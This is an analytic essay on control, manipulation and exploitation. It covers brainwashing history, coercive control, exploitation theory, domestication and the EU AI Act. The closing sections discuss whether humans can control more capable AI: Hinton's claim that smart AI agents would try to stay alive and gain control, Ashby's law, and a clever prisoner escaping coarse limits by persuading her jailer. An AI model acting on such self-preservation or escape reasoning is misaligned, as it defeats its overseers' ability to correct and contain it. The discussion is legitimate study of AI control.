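Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible in the later one. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and that no one else is responsible if determinism is true.

The neuroscientists make the first Plum more selfish with a single press of a button, so they have to know in advance exactly what the extra selfishness will do. If they steered him moment by moment instead, they would have feedback and could step in again if his conscience threatened the plan. They control his decision in both versions, and by Dahl's measure their power over the murder is 1, the maximum.

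### Replies to Pereboom

Some compatibilists give a soft-line reply, arguing that Plum is different in Case 1 and Case 4. Buckareff argues that Plum isn't even acting intentionally in Case 1. He starts with Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire has caused what would satisfy it, but in the wrong way for him to have dropped the man on purpose.

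In Christopher Peacocke's variant, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and chooses to produce the movements that match them. John Bishop argued that the man doesn't control his own body, even if the neurophysiologist has a policy of always matching his intentions, because how the body moves remains "wholly up to" the neurophysiologist. Buckareff holds that Case 1 has the same structure. In ordinary determinism, no second agent has this power, so Plum's action in Case 4 is his own.

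Comparing Plum to the man in Peacocke's example would make sense if someone steered Plum throughout, but it is less convincing when the neuroscientists press a single button. Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between the man's intention and his movement, while Pereboom's neuroscientists act before Plum has made up his mind and then do not interfere again. If someone secretly gives a colleague a drug that makes him irritable, and he shouts at the next person who interrupts him, he still shouts on purpose, even though it may be unfair to blame him.

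Compatibilists who give a hard-line reply accept that the cases are alike and conclude that Plum is responsible in all of them. Michael McKenna, who introduced the terms "soft-line" and "hard-line", suggests starting with Case 4 and working back to Case 1. It is far from obvious that the ordinary man in Case 4 should escape blame, and if nothing important changes between the cases, the same is true of Plum in Case 1. The drawback is that hard-liners must say a man may deserve blame for a murder he would never have committed if strangers had left his brain alone. They do not deny that the neuroscientists control Plum, but their reply implies that a person can be responsible for a decision that someone else controls, and that the neuroscientists can be responsible for it too.

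### Controllers and mere causes

Dennett (2017) thinks the search for a dividing line is a mistake. Replying to Pereboom in *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, he points out that there was no sharp break between reptiles and mammals in evolution, even though no mammal is a reptile. He lists six features of a responsible agent, all of which come in degrees: the agent is well informed, has fairly well-ordered desires, is moved by reasons, is not under another agent's control, can be punished, and could have done otherwise in the sense of having the relevant abilities.

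The fourth feature distinguishes a controlling agent from a mere cause. Dennett compares a person to a drone that carries its controls on board, so no pilot steers it. He adds that being in control never requires the ability to counteract every condition, and that control is easier in a deterministic world than in one where random events interfere.

An agent is more dangerous than a mere cause because it can use what it knows about a person against her. Bad weather can ruin her plans too, but it doesn't adjust when she changes them. Dennett says he would worry about determinism only if he were playing rock, paper, scissors for high stakes against an all-knowing god or demon, who could predict and beat each of his moves.

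The writer Sam Harris said that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agreed in a 2019 lecture, but added that loving one's strings includes protecting them from would-be puppeteers, which requires keeping one's thinking private.

Pereboom answers the claim that another agent makes the difference by imagining a machine that formed by chance and does to Plum what the neuroscientists did. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible in this case. He may be right about that, but Dennett can still be right about control. By the usual tests, a machine with no aim of its own or anyone else's doesn't control Plum, even if it determines everything he does.

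### American prisoners in the Korean War

No one has ever had a button like the one in Case 1, but people have accused several governments and movements of something close to it. The English word "brainwashing" dates from 1950, when the American journalist Edward Hunter used it to describe political indoctrination in China. It became widely known during the Korean War, after dozens of captured American airmen confessed to germ warfare that had not taken place.

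Chinese officials ran a long programme of indoctrination in the prison camps. According to the psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, the officials separated officers and sergeants from their men, rewarded informers so that prisoners stopped trusting each other, held back letters from home, and made the men attend lectures and write self-criticisms.

When the Korean War ended in 1953, prisoners could choose whether to go home. Of roughly 7,140 captured Americans, about 2,700 had died, 4,418 returned and 21, fewer than 1 in 200 of the survivors, refused.

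Even among those 21, some stayed for reasons other than conversion. Some had informed on other prisoners and were afraid of what would happen to them at home. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed to get away from racism. Most of the 21 eventually came back. On the other side, some 14,000 Chinese prisoners, about two-thirds of those held by the United Nations forces, refused to return to China, and anti-communist prisoners had beaten and threatened many of them beforehand. A prisoner's refusal to go home therefore does not by itself show why he refused.

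The camps were much better at producing compliance than belief. Many prisoners signed petitions or made broadcasts, and the airmen confessed after isolation, lack of sleep and threats, then withdrew their confessions once they were free. The withdrawals are imperfect evidence that the airmen never believed what they had confessed, because they risked prosecution if they stood by it. But the simplest explanation is that they gave in to coercion and knew all along that the confessions were false.

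### MKUltra

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) looked for ways to control minds partly out of fear that communist states had already learned how. In April 1953 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, approved the MKUltra programme, led by the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. It grew to 149 projects at some 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals and prisons. The projects covered drugs, hypnosis, electric shock and sensory deprivation.

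Much of this work barely counts as research. CIA officers gave people LSD without telling them and watched what they did, with no comparison group. One of the people drugged, the army scientist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later.

The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whom the CIA funded for several years, tried to erase his patients' habits of mind in Montreal and replace them with better ones. He kept patients asleep with drugs for days or weeks, gave them intensive electric shocks, and played them recorded messages over and over. Some patients lost years of memories, but Cameron never showed that he could instill the habits he wanted.

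Gottlieb concluded that the drugs affected people too unpredictably to be useful in operations, though he had reason to play the programme down. The record is incomplete because the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered the programme's files destroyed in 1973. Investigators have had to rely largely on testimony and on financial papers that escaped destruction, so the surviving record can't prove that every project failed. It contains plenty of proof that the CIA could confuse, frighten and injure people, but none that it could make someone carry out a chosen act against his will.

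### The Unification Church workshops

In the 1970s the suspicion of brainwashing moved to new religions. It grew much stronger in November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in a mass suicide and murder at Jonestown, in Guyana. Barker (1986) recounts in *Religious Movements* that mind control seemed to explain how so many adults could have agreed to die. But nearly 300 of the victims were under 17, and several people had been shot while trying to escape, so nobody can say how many would have obeyed if they had been free to leave.

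Most of the experts who believed in brainwashing were psychologists or psychiatrists, and most sociologists were sceptical. Barker complains that the experts who believed in it seldom studied current members of the religious movements. They relied on former members, particularly those whom "deprogrammers" had kidnapped and held until they gave up their faith. Deprogrammed members condemned the movements much more harshly than those who had left on their own.

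Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, wanted to study everyone who went through the process, whether or not they joined. She chose the Unification Church, whose founder, the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, had a reputation for brainwashing his followers, the "Moonies". In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) explains that she insisted on independent funding and on a list of all British members so that she could draw a random sample. She interviewed members, often for eight hours or more, lived in their centres, and gave questionnaires to them and to comparison groups.

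The central part of the study followed more than 1,000 people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. The church controlled nearly everything about the surroundings. Guests had no contact with the outside world, could rarely talk without a member present, and were often accompanied even on the way to the bathroom. Barker tested the hypothesis, set out in *In God’s Name*, that this environment alone would determine whether guests joined. If so, everyone who attended should have joined.

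About 90% of guests did not join. Most who did left within two years, without help from deprogrammers. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 4% of guests were full-time members two years later. By Shepherd's measure, the recruiters' control was about 0.10 if success meant getting a guest to join, and about 0.04 if it meant having the guest as a full-time member two years later.

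These results show that the workshop was not irresistible, but it could still have been powerful. Critics of the church pointed out that 4% is a remarkable result for a weekend, since these people gave up careers and homes to work for the movement full-time. But all the guests had agreed to come, and nobody measured how many similar people would have joined without a workshop. Barker met a few members who had joined after only reading the church's scripture. By Dahl's measure, the workshop's power over joining was therefore at most about 0.10, and only among people already willing to spend a weekend there.

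Other researchers have since argued that brainwashing better explains why people stay in such groups than why they join. The high turnover is some evidence against that theory too, though it is weak evidence about the few who remained. Barker's opponents also called her an apologist for cults, partly because she spent so much time with them.

An American study, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, reached much the same figures. It tested people at intervals during a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and eventually 9% joined. Those who joined believed no more strongly, and felt no closer to the group, than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. The comparison is weak because, according to Barker, the sample was only 104 people, so only about nine joined. But it suggests that personal ties outside a group may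 protect people from joining better than scepticism does.

### Coercive control

Isolation is also a major means of control in abusive relationships. The American sociologist Evan Stark used the term "coercive control" for a pattern of abuse in which one partner isolates, watches and regulates the other, with or without frequent violence. Coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years.

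In an invented but typical case, a man keeps his partner's wages, reads her messages and times her trips to the shops. He quarrels with her friends until they stop calling. If she is ten minutes late, he interrogates her for an hour, and sometimes he breaks something. He doesn't tell her what to think, and she may privately despise him. But she comes straight home, wears what he likes and turns down a job she wanted.

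This is a feedback loop in which the man monitors whether she follows his rules and punishes her when she doesn't, so that she complies again. Ashby's law explains why isolating her helps him. A friend with a spare room, a salary or a sympathetic colleague could each upset his control, so removing any of them leaves him one fewer disturbance to counter. Once she can't tell when he is checking, she begins to enforce the rules on herself, so he needs to do less and less.

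Most of this is coercion combined with control over the conditions she lives in. Her judgement may be sound, since obeying can be the safest choice. Part of it may come closer to mind control. If he keeps insisting that she misremembers their arguments, and nobody else is around to confirm her version, she may stop trusting her own memory and start relying on his.

The cult member Barker calls Amy went through something similar, which ended in an attempted hijacking. She was an idealistic woman in her early twenties who joined through a yoga class. The group cut her off from her family and separated members who became close friends, so that everyone around her appeared to agree with the leaders. She fasted, slept little and feared punishment, and her trainer sexually abused her. Barker insists that Amy became a terrorist gradually, rather than at the press of a button, and that the change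 depended on her original desire to matter and to improve the world. Her guru probably didn't know she existed, but he could command her obedience because his organisation controlled the conditions in which she lived and made decisions.

Evidence about coercive control comes largely from people who got out or asked for help, a weakness Barker also found in research on cults. No one can run an experiment on coercive control either. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how abusers operate, but much less about how often they fail.

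### Which parts of mind control people have achieved

Mind control requires changing what a person wants without going through her judgement, and producing the particular result the controller intends. People have managed each of these separately. Certain drugs for Parkinson's disease, for instance, leave a minority of patients with a compulsive urge to gamble, but no doctor chose that urge, and no one can use the drugs to produce a different urge of their choosing. Interrogators and abusive partners can often bring about the particular behaviour they want, but mainly by making every alternative worse.

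Nobody has publicly demonstrated a method that gives an unwilling adult a chosen belief or desire that lasts after the pressure stops. Slow influence on people who are willing, or too young to object, is harder to rule out. The Unification Church had its best opportunity for this with children raised in it by their parents. When Barker returned to the question about 25 years later, a large majority of the first group to grow up that way had left.

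## What is exploitation, and does it require control?

Nine in ten people who attended the Unification Church's workshops never joined, so the recruiters had little control over them. A critic could still accuse the church of exploiting those who did join, because they gave up careers and homes to work for it. That accusation depends on what the church gained from its members and whether the bargain was fair, not on how reliably it could recruit them.

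In ethics, exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that using another person's weakness isn't always unfair, as when a chess player attacks a gap in his opponent's defence. The exploiter also has to gain something, or at least try to. A manager who rejects applicants because of their race wrongs them without exploiting them, since he gains nothing from it. A hospital that works its junior doctors long hours for low pay may well be exploiting them.

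### When both sides gain

A hiker lost in the desert meets a man who offers her a bottle of water for $1,000. She needs it to survive and has the money, so she buys it. Most people would say he exploited her, even though she agreed to the deal and is far better off with it than without it.

The size of the seller's share of the gains doesn't explain why the deal seems unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million and the water is worth almost nothing to the seller, she gains $999,000 and he gains only $1,000. If taking too large a share were what made someone an exploiter, the hiker would be the exploiter, since she gets 99.9% of the gains.

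In 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a better test, which compares the actual price with the price in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If the bottle would sell for $5 in such a market, including the cost of carrying it into the desert, the seller has overcharged the hiker by $995. The hiker is better off than if she had never met the seller, but worse off than if he had charged her a fair price.

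John Locke made a similar argument in 1661. He thought a corn merchant could charge more in a town close to famine, because that was the going rate there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100, just because the captain had to pay.

Wertheimer's test needs an account of which pressures matter, because pressure and ignorance don't always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and universities charge students for information they lack. Hillel Steiner's theory counts only pressures that result from an earlier injustice. Under that theory, if the hiker got lost through her own poor planning, the water seller wouldn't be exploiting her. But Matt Zwolinski argues that a rescuer who demanded everything the hiker owned would still be exploiting her.

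Some philosophers doubt that a deal like this is wrong at all. Suppose a trader drives to a town that has lost power in a storm and sells generators at three times the usual price. He had no duty to go. If his customers agreed to the price and gained from the deal, it is hard to see how going was worse than staying at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of this reasoning. But *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases the victim's consent is valid, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, these cases aren't wrong.

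Wertheimer's account doesn't require the exploiter to control anyone. Suppose a woman prices a painting at £5 at a garage sale, and a dealer who sees that it is worth £50,000 buys it. An informed market would never have produced that price, so by Wertheimer's test he has taken unfair advantage of her. But she set the price before he arrived, without any influence from him.

### Exploitation as a use of power

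Vrousalis (2013) argues in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* that exploitation is domination for self-enrichment. In this sense, one person dominates another by getting her to treat his power over her as a reason to do what he wants. This is narrower than the republican idea of domination, which covers even a master who never gives an order. The water seller fits Vrousalis's account, since the hiker pays him $1,000 only because he has the water. The art dealer doesn't, because the widow didn't know he had any advantage over her.

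If Vrousalis is right, exploitation comes close to requiring control, at least over the act that makes the exploiter richer. The hiker would almost never give a stranger $1,000, but she almost certainly will if she would otherwise die of thirst. By Dahl's measure, the seller's power over her payment is therefore close to 1. He could probably have made her carry his bags instead, so he also has some of the range that Dennett's definition requires.

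Richard Arneson objects that people often profit from each other's needs without doing anything wrong. A shopkeeper who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer profits from her hunger, but he doesn't exploit her unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis (2016) replied that Arneson's view misses some real cases of exploitation and makes the word a synonym for unfairness. The sandwich is also a doubtful counterexample. If the customer could go to the shop next door, this shopkeeper's power over her isn't the reason she buys from him. If his is the only shop for fifty miles, it may be, but then he can also overcharge her, and the two theories are likely to agree.

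The political theorist Robert Goodin bases his account of exploitation on vulnerability instead. He thinks people exploit others when they press an advantage against someone they ought to protect, whatever made that person vulnerable. His account covers victims who can't bargain, such as infants, more easily than one based on prices does.

### Four combinations of exploitation and control

In biology, one organism exploits another if it gains at the other's expense. This definition doesn't involve fairness, so a tick exploits a deer without wronging it. In both biology and ethics, exploitation can occur with or without control.

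| | One party controls the other | Neither party controls the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitation | A farmer keeps a hen in a battery cage | A cuckoo leaves its egg in a warbler's nest |
| No exploitation | A guardian stops a child from running into the road | Two people agree on a price for a used television |

The farmer controls the hen's food, space and lifespan, and much of her egg-laying. Hens lay more when the days are long, so he can keep them laying through the winter by leaving the lights on. Breeding has increased egg-laying even more. The red junglefowl, the chicken's main wild ancestor, lays only four to eight eggs a year according to *Origin of the domestic chicken from modern biological and zooarchaeological approaches*, while a commercial hen lays around 300. Her mind has probably changed much less. *Thinking chickens* finds no evidence that domestication has substantially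 altered how chickens think or perceive. Even under the farmer's control, a caged hen still goes through the motions of dust-bathing when she has no dust.

Making so many eggshells harms the hen by weakening her bones. Whether the farmer also exploits her in the ethical sense depends on whether a hen can be treated unfairly. Wertheimer's test doesn't help, because the hen isn't selling anything, and she can hardly treat the farmer's power as a reason in the way Vrousalis describes. Goodin's account fits best, if people have a duty to protect hens.

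A female cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and flies away. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest, and the warblers feed it until it is several times their size. The mother cuckoo gains a chick and the warblers lose a brood, but she can't correct their behaviour if they throw her egg out or abandon the nest. She relies on a feeding response they already had, much as some parasites benefit from a host's own reaction to infection. Her chick is a harder case because it begs more when it is hungrier, and the warblers respond by bringing more food. This feedback loop gives the chick some control over how much it eats, the same kind of control the warblers' own chicks would have had over their parents.

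A guardian who grabs a child at the roadside controls where the child goes, but for the child's benefit. The same guardian would exploit the child by keeping him home from school to work unpaid in the family shop. The guardian may have just as much control in both cases, so the difference is who benefits.

In the television sale, the seller would accept anything above $50 and the buyer would pay anything up to $100. They agree on $75, which leaves each $25 better off. Each influenced the other's offer, but neither could have made the other accept a price outside that range, and both could have walked away.

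### Domestication

Farmers now control chickens about as closely as people control any animal, but the relationship didn't start that way. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, report that dry rice farming attracted red junglefowl, and that chickens took more than 500 years to become part of the human diet. The birds moved in because farming created a good place for them to live.

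Biologists and archaeologists disagree about whether domestication requires control. Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a mutualism, a relationship in which two species evolve together and both benefit. One species takes on significant influence over the other's reproduction and care to get a more predictable supply of a resource, and members of the other species do better inside the relationship than outside it. The word "influence" fits because the domesticator may affect which animals breed without being able to produce whatever traits it wants.

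*Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes three proposed routes by which animals become domesticated. On the commensal route, animals are drawn to places where another species lives. On the prey route, hunters begin to manage the animals they hunt. On the directed route, people set out to domesticate a species. Only the last two require the domesticator to act intentionally.

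In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined dozens of published definitions and found nine recurring conditions, including that one organism controls the other. They argue for keeping only two, that the change is heritable and that it happens across a population. They also quote Darwin's description of unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value and destroy the others without any thought of altering the breed. Those people controlled which animals lived, but not how the breed changed as a result.

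Farmers sometimes changed plants in ways they would have tried to prevent. Rye and oats probably began as weeds in fields of other cereals. When farmers pulled up the weeds they could recognise, the ones that looked most like the crop survived to set seed. Weeding produced weeds that were harder to remove, although some eventually became crops.

Lord and colleagues leave control out of their definition of domestication, which is evolution in response to an environment created by humans. They call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself in any other environment. By this standard, house sparrows and probably bed bugs are domestic, although nobody controls them. Horses are not, because herds can sustain themselves without people. A rider may therefore control an animal that isn't domestic, while between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. This definition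 is useful for tracking dependence, but it is far from what farmers mean by "domestic".

### Did wheat domesticate humans?

In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud" and writes that wheat, rice, potatoes and a few other plants "domesticated homo sapiens, rather than vice versa". The Western Livestock Journal's *History's biggest fraud* calls his attempt to justify the word "fraud" feeble. The archaeologist David Rindos had already asked who domesticated whom, and answered that one could just as well describe plants as choosing humans to protect and spread them. *Anthropogenic Seed Dispersal* (2020), a summary of Spengler's work from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, similarly describes plants that "recruited humans for seed dispersal".

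The serious point behind these phrases is that early farmers could have worked harder for wheat than was good for them, while wheat spread. Wheat was once a wild grass, and it now covers enormous areas because people clear land for it, water it and kill its competitors. Farming also harmed people's health. Lord and colleagues list worse teeth, shortages of vitamins and minerals, and new diseases from livestock, probably including measles.

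But if domestication requires heritable change, there is little evidence that wheat domesticated humans. The best evidence is that some farming populations have extra copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme. Spengler and colleagues count an increase in this enzyme as one of the few clear examples left of humans evolving to suit farming. Lord and colleagues are more doubtful, citing research that dates selection on the gene to hundreds of thousands of years before agriculture.

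The claim is even weaker as a claim about control. A wheat plant can steer its roots towards water, but none of its responses brings farmers to a particular state. If a village switches from wheat to barley, the wheat doesn't respond in a way that makes the villagers switch back. Natural selection can favour wheat that suits farmers better, and over many generations this might make them more likely to plant it, but then the wheat is changing to fit the farmers. People can also change wheat on purpose, as twentieth-century breeders did when they developed shorter wheat that wouldn't fall over under the weight of its grain.

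So wheat had a huge influence on people without controlling them. It may have exploited some early farmers in the biological sense, if it gained by leaving them worse off, but a plant can't treat anyone unfairly, as rulers could. Grain is easy to tax because it stands in a known field and ripens at a known time, and a farmer who depends on it can't easily leave. Other people may have been partly to blame for what happened to the farmers who lost most from agriculture.

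### Why people don't trade with ants

People who discuss advanced AI sometimes hope that it would trade with humans instead of harming them. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that this reply is mistaken about ants. Ants could help people with jobs such as cleaning pipes, mending small cracks and driving off other insects, and people can't get most of these services by force.

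Grace estimates what the ants would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 in sugar. She offers them $5 a day to sweep the floor of a small cafeteria. She guesses that a day's crumbs there weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. The ants could manage that, since a colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. Her estimate of their work is probably low, because a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must gather far more than 70 grams.

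Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If they could, people might put out a plate of honey in the garden in return for the ants leaving the kitchen. AI systems can communicate with people, so she thinks comparing people's position with AI to ants' position with people fails at the most important point. She accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, but argues that this needn't happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

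Critics answer that communication isn't enough for trade. People communicate well with dogs but own and breed them, and seldom bargain with them. Slaves could talk to their owners, who forced them to work anyway. Ants might also lack the memory to keep a promise, or the flexibility to clean a room properly, even if someone taught them language.

How a stronger party treats a worker also depends on what it would cost to force him to work, replace him or remove him. Suppose his labour is worth $50 a day to the stronger party, and he needs $20 a day to live. Any wage between $20 and $50 leaves both better off. But if the stronger party could force him to work by spending $20 on his keep and $10 on guards, it has no reason to pay him more than $30. They can still agree on a wage, but the threat of force keeps it down, which is exploitation on Vrousalis's account. If a machine can do the job for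 $15, the stronger party no longer has a reason to pay him enough to live on or to force him to work. It may ignore him if he has nothing else it wants. But if he lives on land that is worth more to it than the cost of removing him, it has a reason to drive him out or kill him.

Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and resources. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on, or that the stronger one will leave its land alone. Working horses understood their drivers' signals, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after engines took over most of their work.

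These calculations assume that the stronger party cares only about its own gain. Its values and the rules it lives under can also change the outcome. People protect gorillas and feed garden birds, for example, and they obey laws against theft. Without such values or rules, a weaker party does best when it has something the stronger one wants, can't take by force and can't get more easily elsewhere.

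Once a party has nothing that anyone wants, nobody can exploit it, but it may be worse off than before. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that unemployed people may be oppressed but aren't exploited unless somebody gains from their lack of work.

### Manipulation and exploitation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats manipulation and exploitation as separate offences. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only when the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

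Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require this impairment, but instead requires that the system take advantage of a particular weakness. For example, someone in desperate need of money may understand that a loan is ruinous and still take it.

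The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of both. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to swindle someone uses a deceptive technique. A toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly dangerous challenges exploits their age, and an algorithm that targets people in poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans exploits their economic situation. The same system could break both rules, for instance by imitating a grandson's voice to swindle a grandfather with dementia.

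The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

Neither rule requires control. A harmful effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Act could therefore cover a chatbot whose designers only wanted people to keep talking, if it met the other conditions.

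The Act's idea of exploitation also differs from the philosophers'. It doesn't require anyone to gain, and an unfair deal counts only if it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. If an AI system sold water to lost hikers for $1,000 a bottle, a court would have to decide whether the overcharge was a significant harm to people whose lives the water saved.

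## Can a less capable party control a more capable one?

A newborn baby is far less capable than the adults who care for it, yet it can get them out of bed four times a night. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton wants companies to give AI systems "maternal instincts" because he expects any smart AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control.

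Hinton had made the claim more cautiously before. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he called a baby's control of its mother the only *good* example he knew of. He added that the two don't differ much in intelligence and that it took a lot of evolution to produce that control.

### What the baby controls

A baby controls only a narrow part of its mother's behaviour. When it is hungry it cries, the mother feeds it, and it stops. This feedback loop uses the mother's attention to keep the baby fed and comfortable, and it copes with disturbances because the baby keeps crying if she is asleep or in another room. Suppose she comes within five minutes on 95 of 100 occasions when it cries, and on 15 of 100 when it doesn't (these figures are invented). By Dahl's measure, the baby's power over her coming is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. Its power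 over where she works or whom she marries is close to zero.

Even within this narrow range, the mother decides which demands to meet. A baby screams when a nurse vaccinates it, and the mother holds it still. She usually responds to its screams because she cares about its welfare, and she overrules them here for the same reason. She also controls the baby's living conditions, including what it eats and where it sleeps.

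A baby's cry would have little power over its mother if she didn't care about the baby. A neighbour who hears the same cry may ignore it. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* quotes Hinton's explanation that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones affect her, and that she gets rewards for being nice to it. Evolution gave the mother these motives, so the baby didn't have to create them. A parent's motives can also respond to the wrong party, as when a warbler feeds a cuckoo chick.

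Hinton's proposal therefore offers people less control than the word suggests. According to TechCentral.ie, he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and nobody can fire their mother. But the power to dismiss is one of the main ways in which a weaker party controls a stronger one. People with an AI mother might be very well looked after, but they would depend on her judgement about what was good for them. (TechCentral.ie also complains that the metaphor assumes care is feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, though the argument would work just as well with a father.)

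### Other ways for the weaker party to have control

In letters to the *Guardian* published on 3 January 2025, two readers said that Hinton had missed some obvious cases, and they proposed different ones (Withers and Burt, 2025, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Rachel Withers's example is the coronavirus, which has no intelligence but changed how people behaved all over the world. This was influence on a huge scale but hardly control, because many people stayed at home to stop the virus from spreading, and if a virus has any built-in target, it is to spread.

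George Burt makes the better objection, using slavery and political oppression, which he thinks succeed or fail regardless of who is more intelligent. Many slaves must have been cleverer than their owners, but that didn't free them, because the owners had weapons, the law and each other's support. This shows that intelligence alone doesn't determine who controls whom. But the owners as a group were much better able to get their way than the slaves, so they were not the weaker party in every sense.

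Capability here means intelligence, knowledge and skill. If it meant the ability to win any conflict, a less capable party could, by definition, never control a more capable one against its will. A party with less intelligence, knowledge or skill can make up for it in at least four ways.

| What the weaker party relies on | Example | What it controls | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care | A cat wakes its owner for breakfast | When it eats | The owner decides the cat should go on a diet |
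| Incentives | Voters can remove a minister at the next election | Policies whose results they notice | The minister no longer needs their votes |
| Legal authority | A board of non-experts can dismiss an expert manager | Who runs the organisation | Other people stop treating its decisions as binding |
| Having shaped the other party's goals | An elderly father relies on the daughter he raised to manage his money | Roughly how she treats him | Her values turn out differently from what he hoped |

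The cat is in much the same position as the baby. It controls small things its owner is happy to grant, but the owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down.

Voters need little expertise to exert some control over ministers, and they don't need ministers to care about them. Most voters know far less about monetary policy than the people who make it, but they can tell whether prices have risen and vote accordingly. This control is weak when a policy takes twenty years to show results or when ministers control what voters hear.

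A company's board may also understand the business much less well than its managers do. It can still dismiss them because banks, courts and employees will act on its decision. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it needed the staff to accept the decision. Legal authority is therefore a doubtful example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, because it depends on many other people who are together much stronger than the manager.

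The elderly father may be too confused to check his daughter's accounts. He relies on a conscience that he helped to form forty years earlier and can no longer correct. People who build AI systems may have a similar chance to shape a system early. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who think humans' key advantage over a much more intelligent machine is that its designers decide its goals.

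Hinton doubts that designers have this much control. In the Nobel interview, he says that people write the procedure a neural network uses to learn, but the network gets its structure from data, not from programmers. He compares training such a system to raising a child, in which rewards and punishments help but good examples matter most. If he is right, the people who build AI are in the father's position and can't be sure how it will turn out.

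### The argument from requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to imply that a less capable controller must fail, because the more capable party has more possible moves than the controller has replies.

A small shortage of responses matters much more when the disturbances come from an opponent who can find and exploit it than when they come at random. Suppose a controller has 9 responses and can accept any of 10 outcomes, while the other side has 100 possible moves. In Ashby's basic case, the controller can deal with at most 9 × 10 = 90 of those moves. If the moves came at random, as gusts of wind do, it could succeed nine times in ten. But an opponent who knows the uncovered moves will choose one of them every time, and the controller will always fail.

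Brcic and Yampolskiy note in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) that the proof of the law assumes a regulator with perfect information and infinite speed. In practice, a controller that reacts slowly or can't see what its opponent is doing won't do as well as the law allows.

Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument that a device that works by correcting errors can never be perfect, because it can respond to a disturbance only after the disturbance has caused an error. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heat only after the room has cooled slightly. The delay is harmless in an office, but feedback can't help if the first serious error is permanent. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a catastrophic outcome as one from which the controller can never return to a desired state.

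The argument therefore holds when the less capable party seeks detailed control over an opponent who resists. A chess beginner can't control or even predict a grandmaster's moves.

But a jailer who doesn't know the rules of chess can keep the same grandmaster in a cell. He only cares whether she is still there, and he doesn't need a separate reply to each of her plans because the wall stops thousands of them. A weaker party can impose coarse limits like this much more easily than detailed control. However, the wall doesn't stop plans such as persuading the jailer to open the door, and the cleverer the prisoner is, the more likely she is to think of something he never considered.

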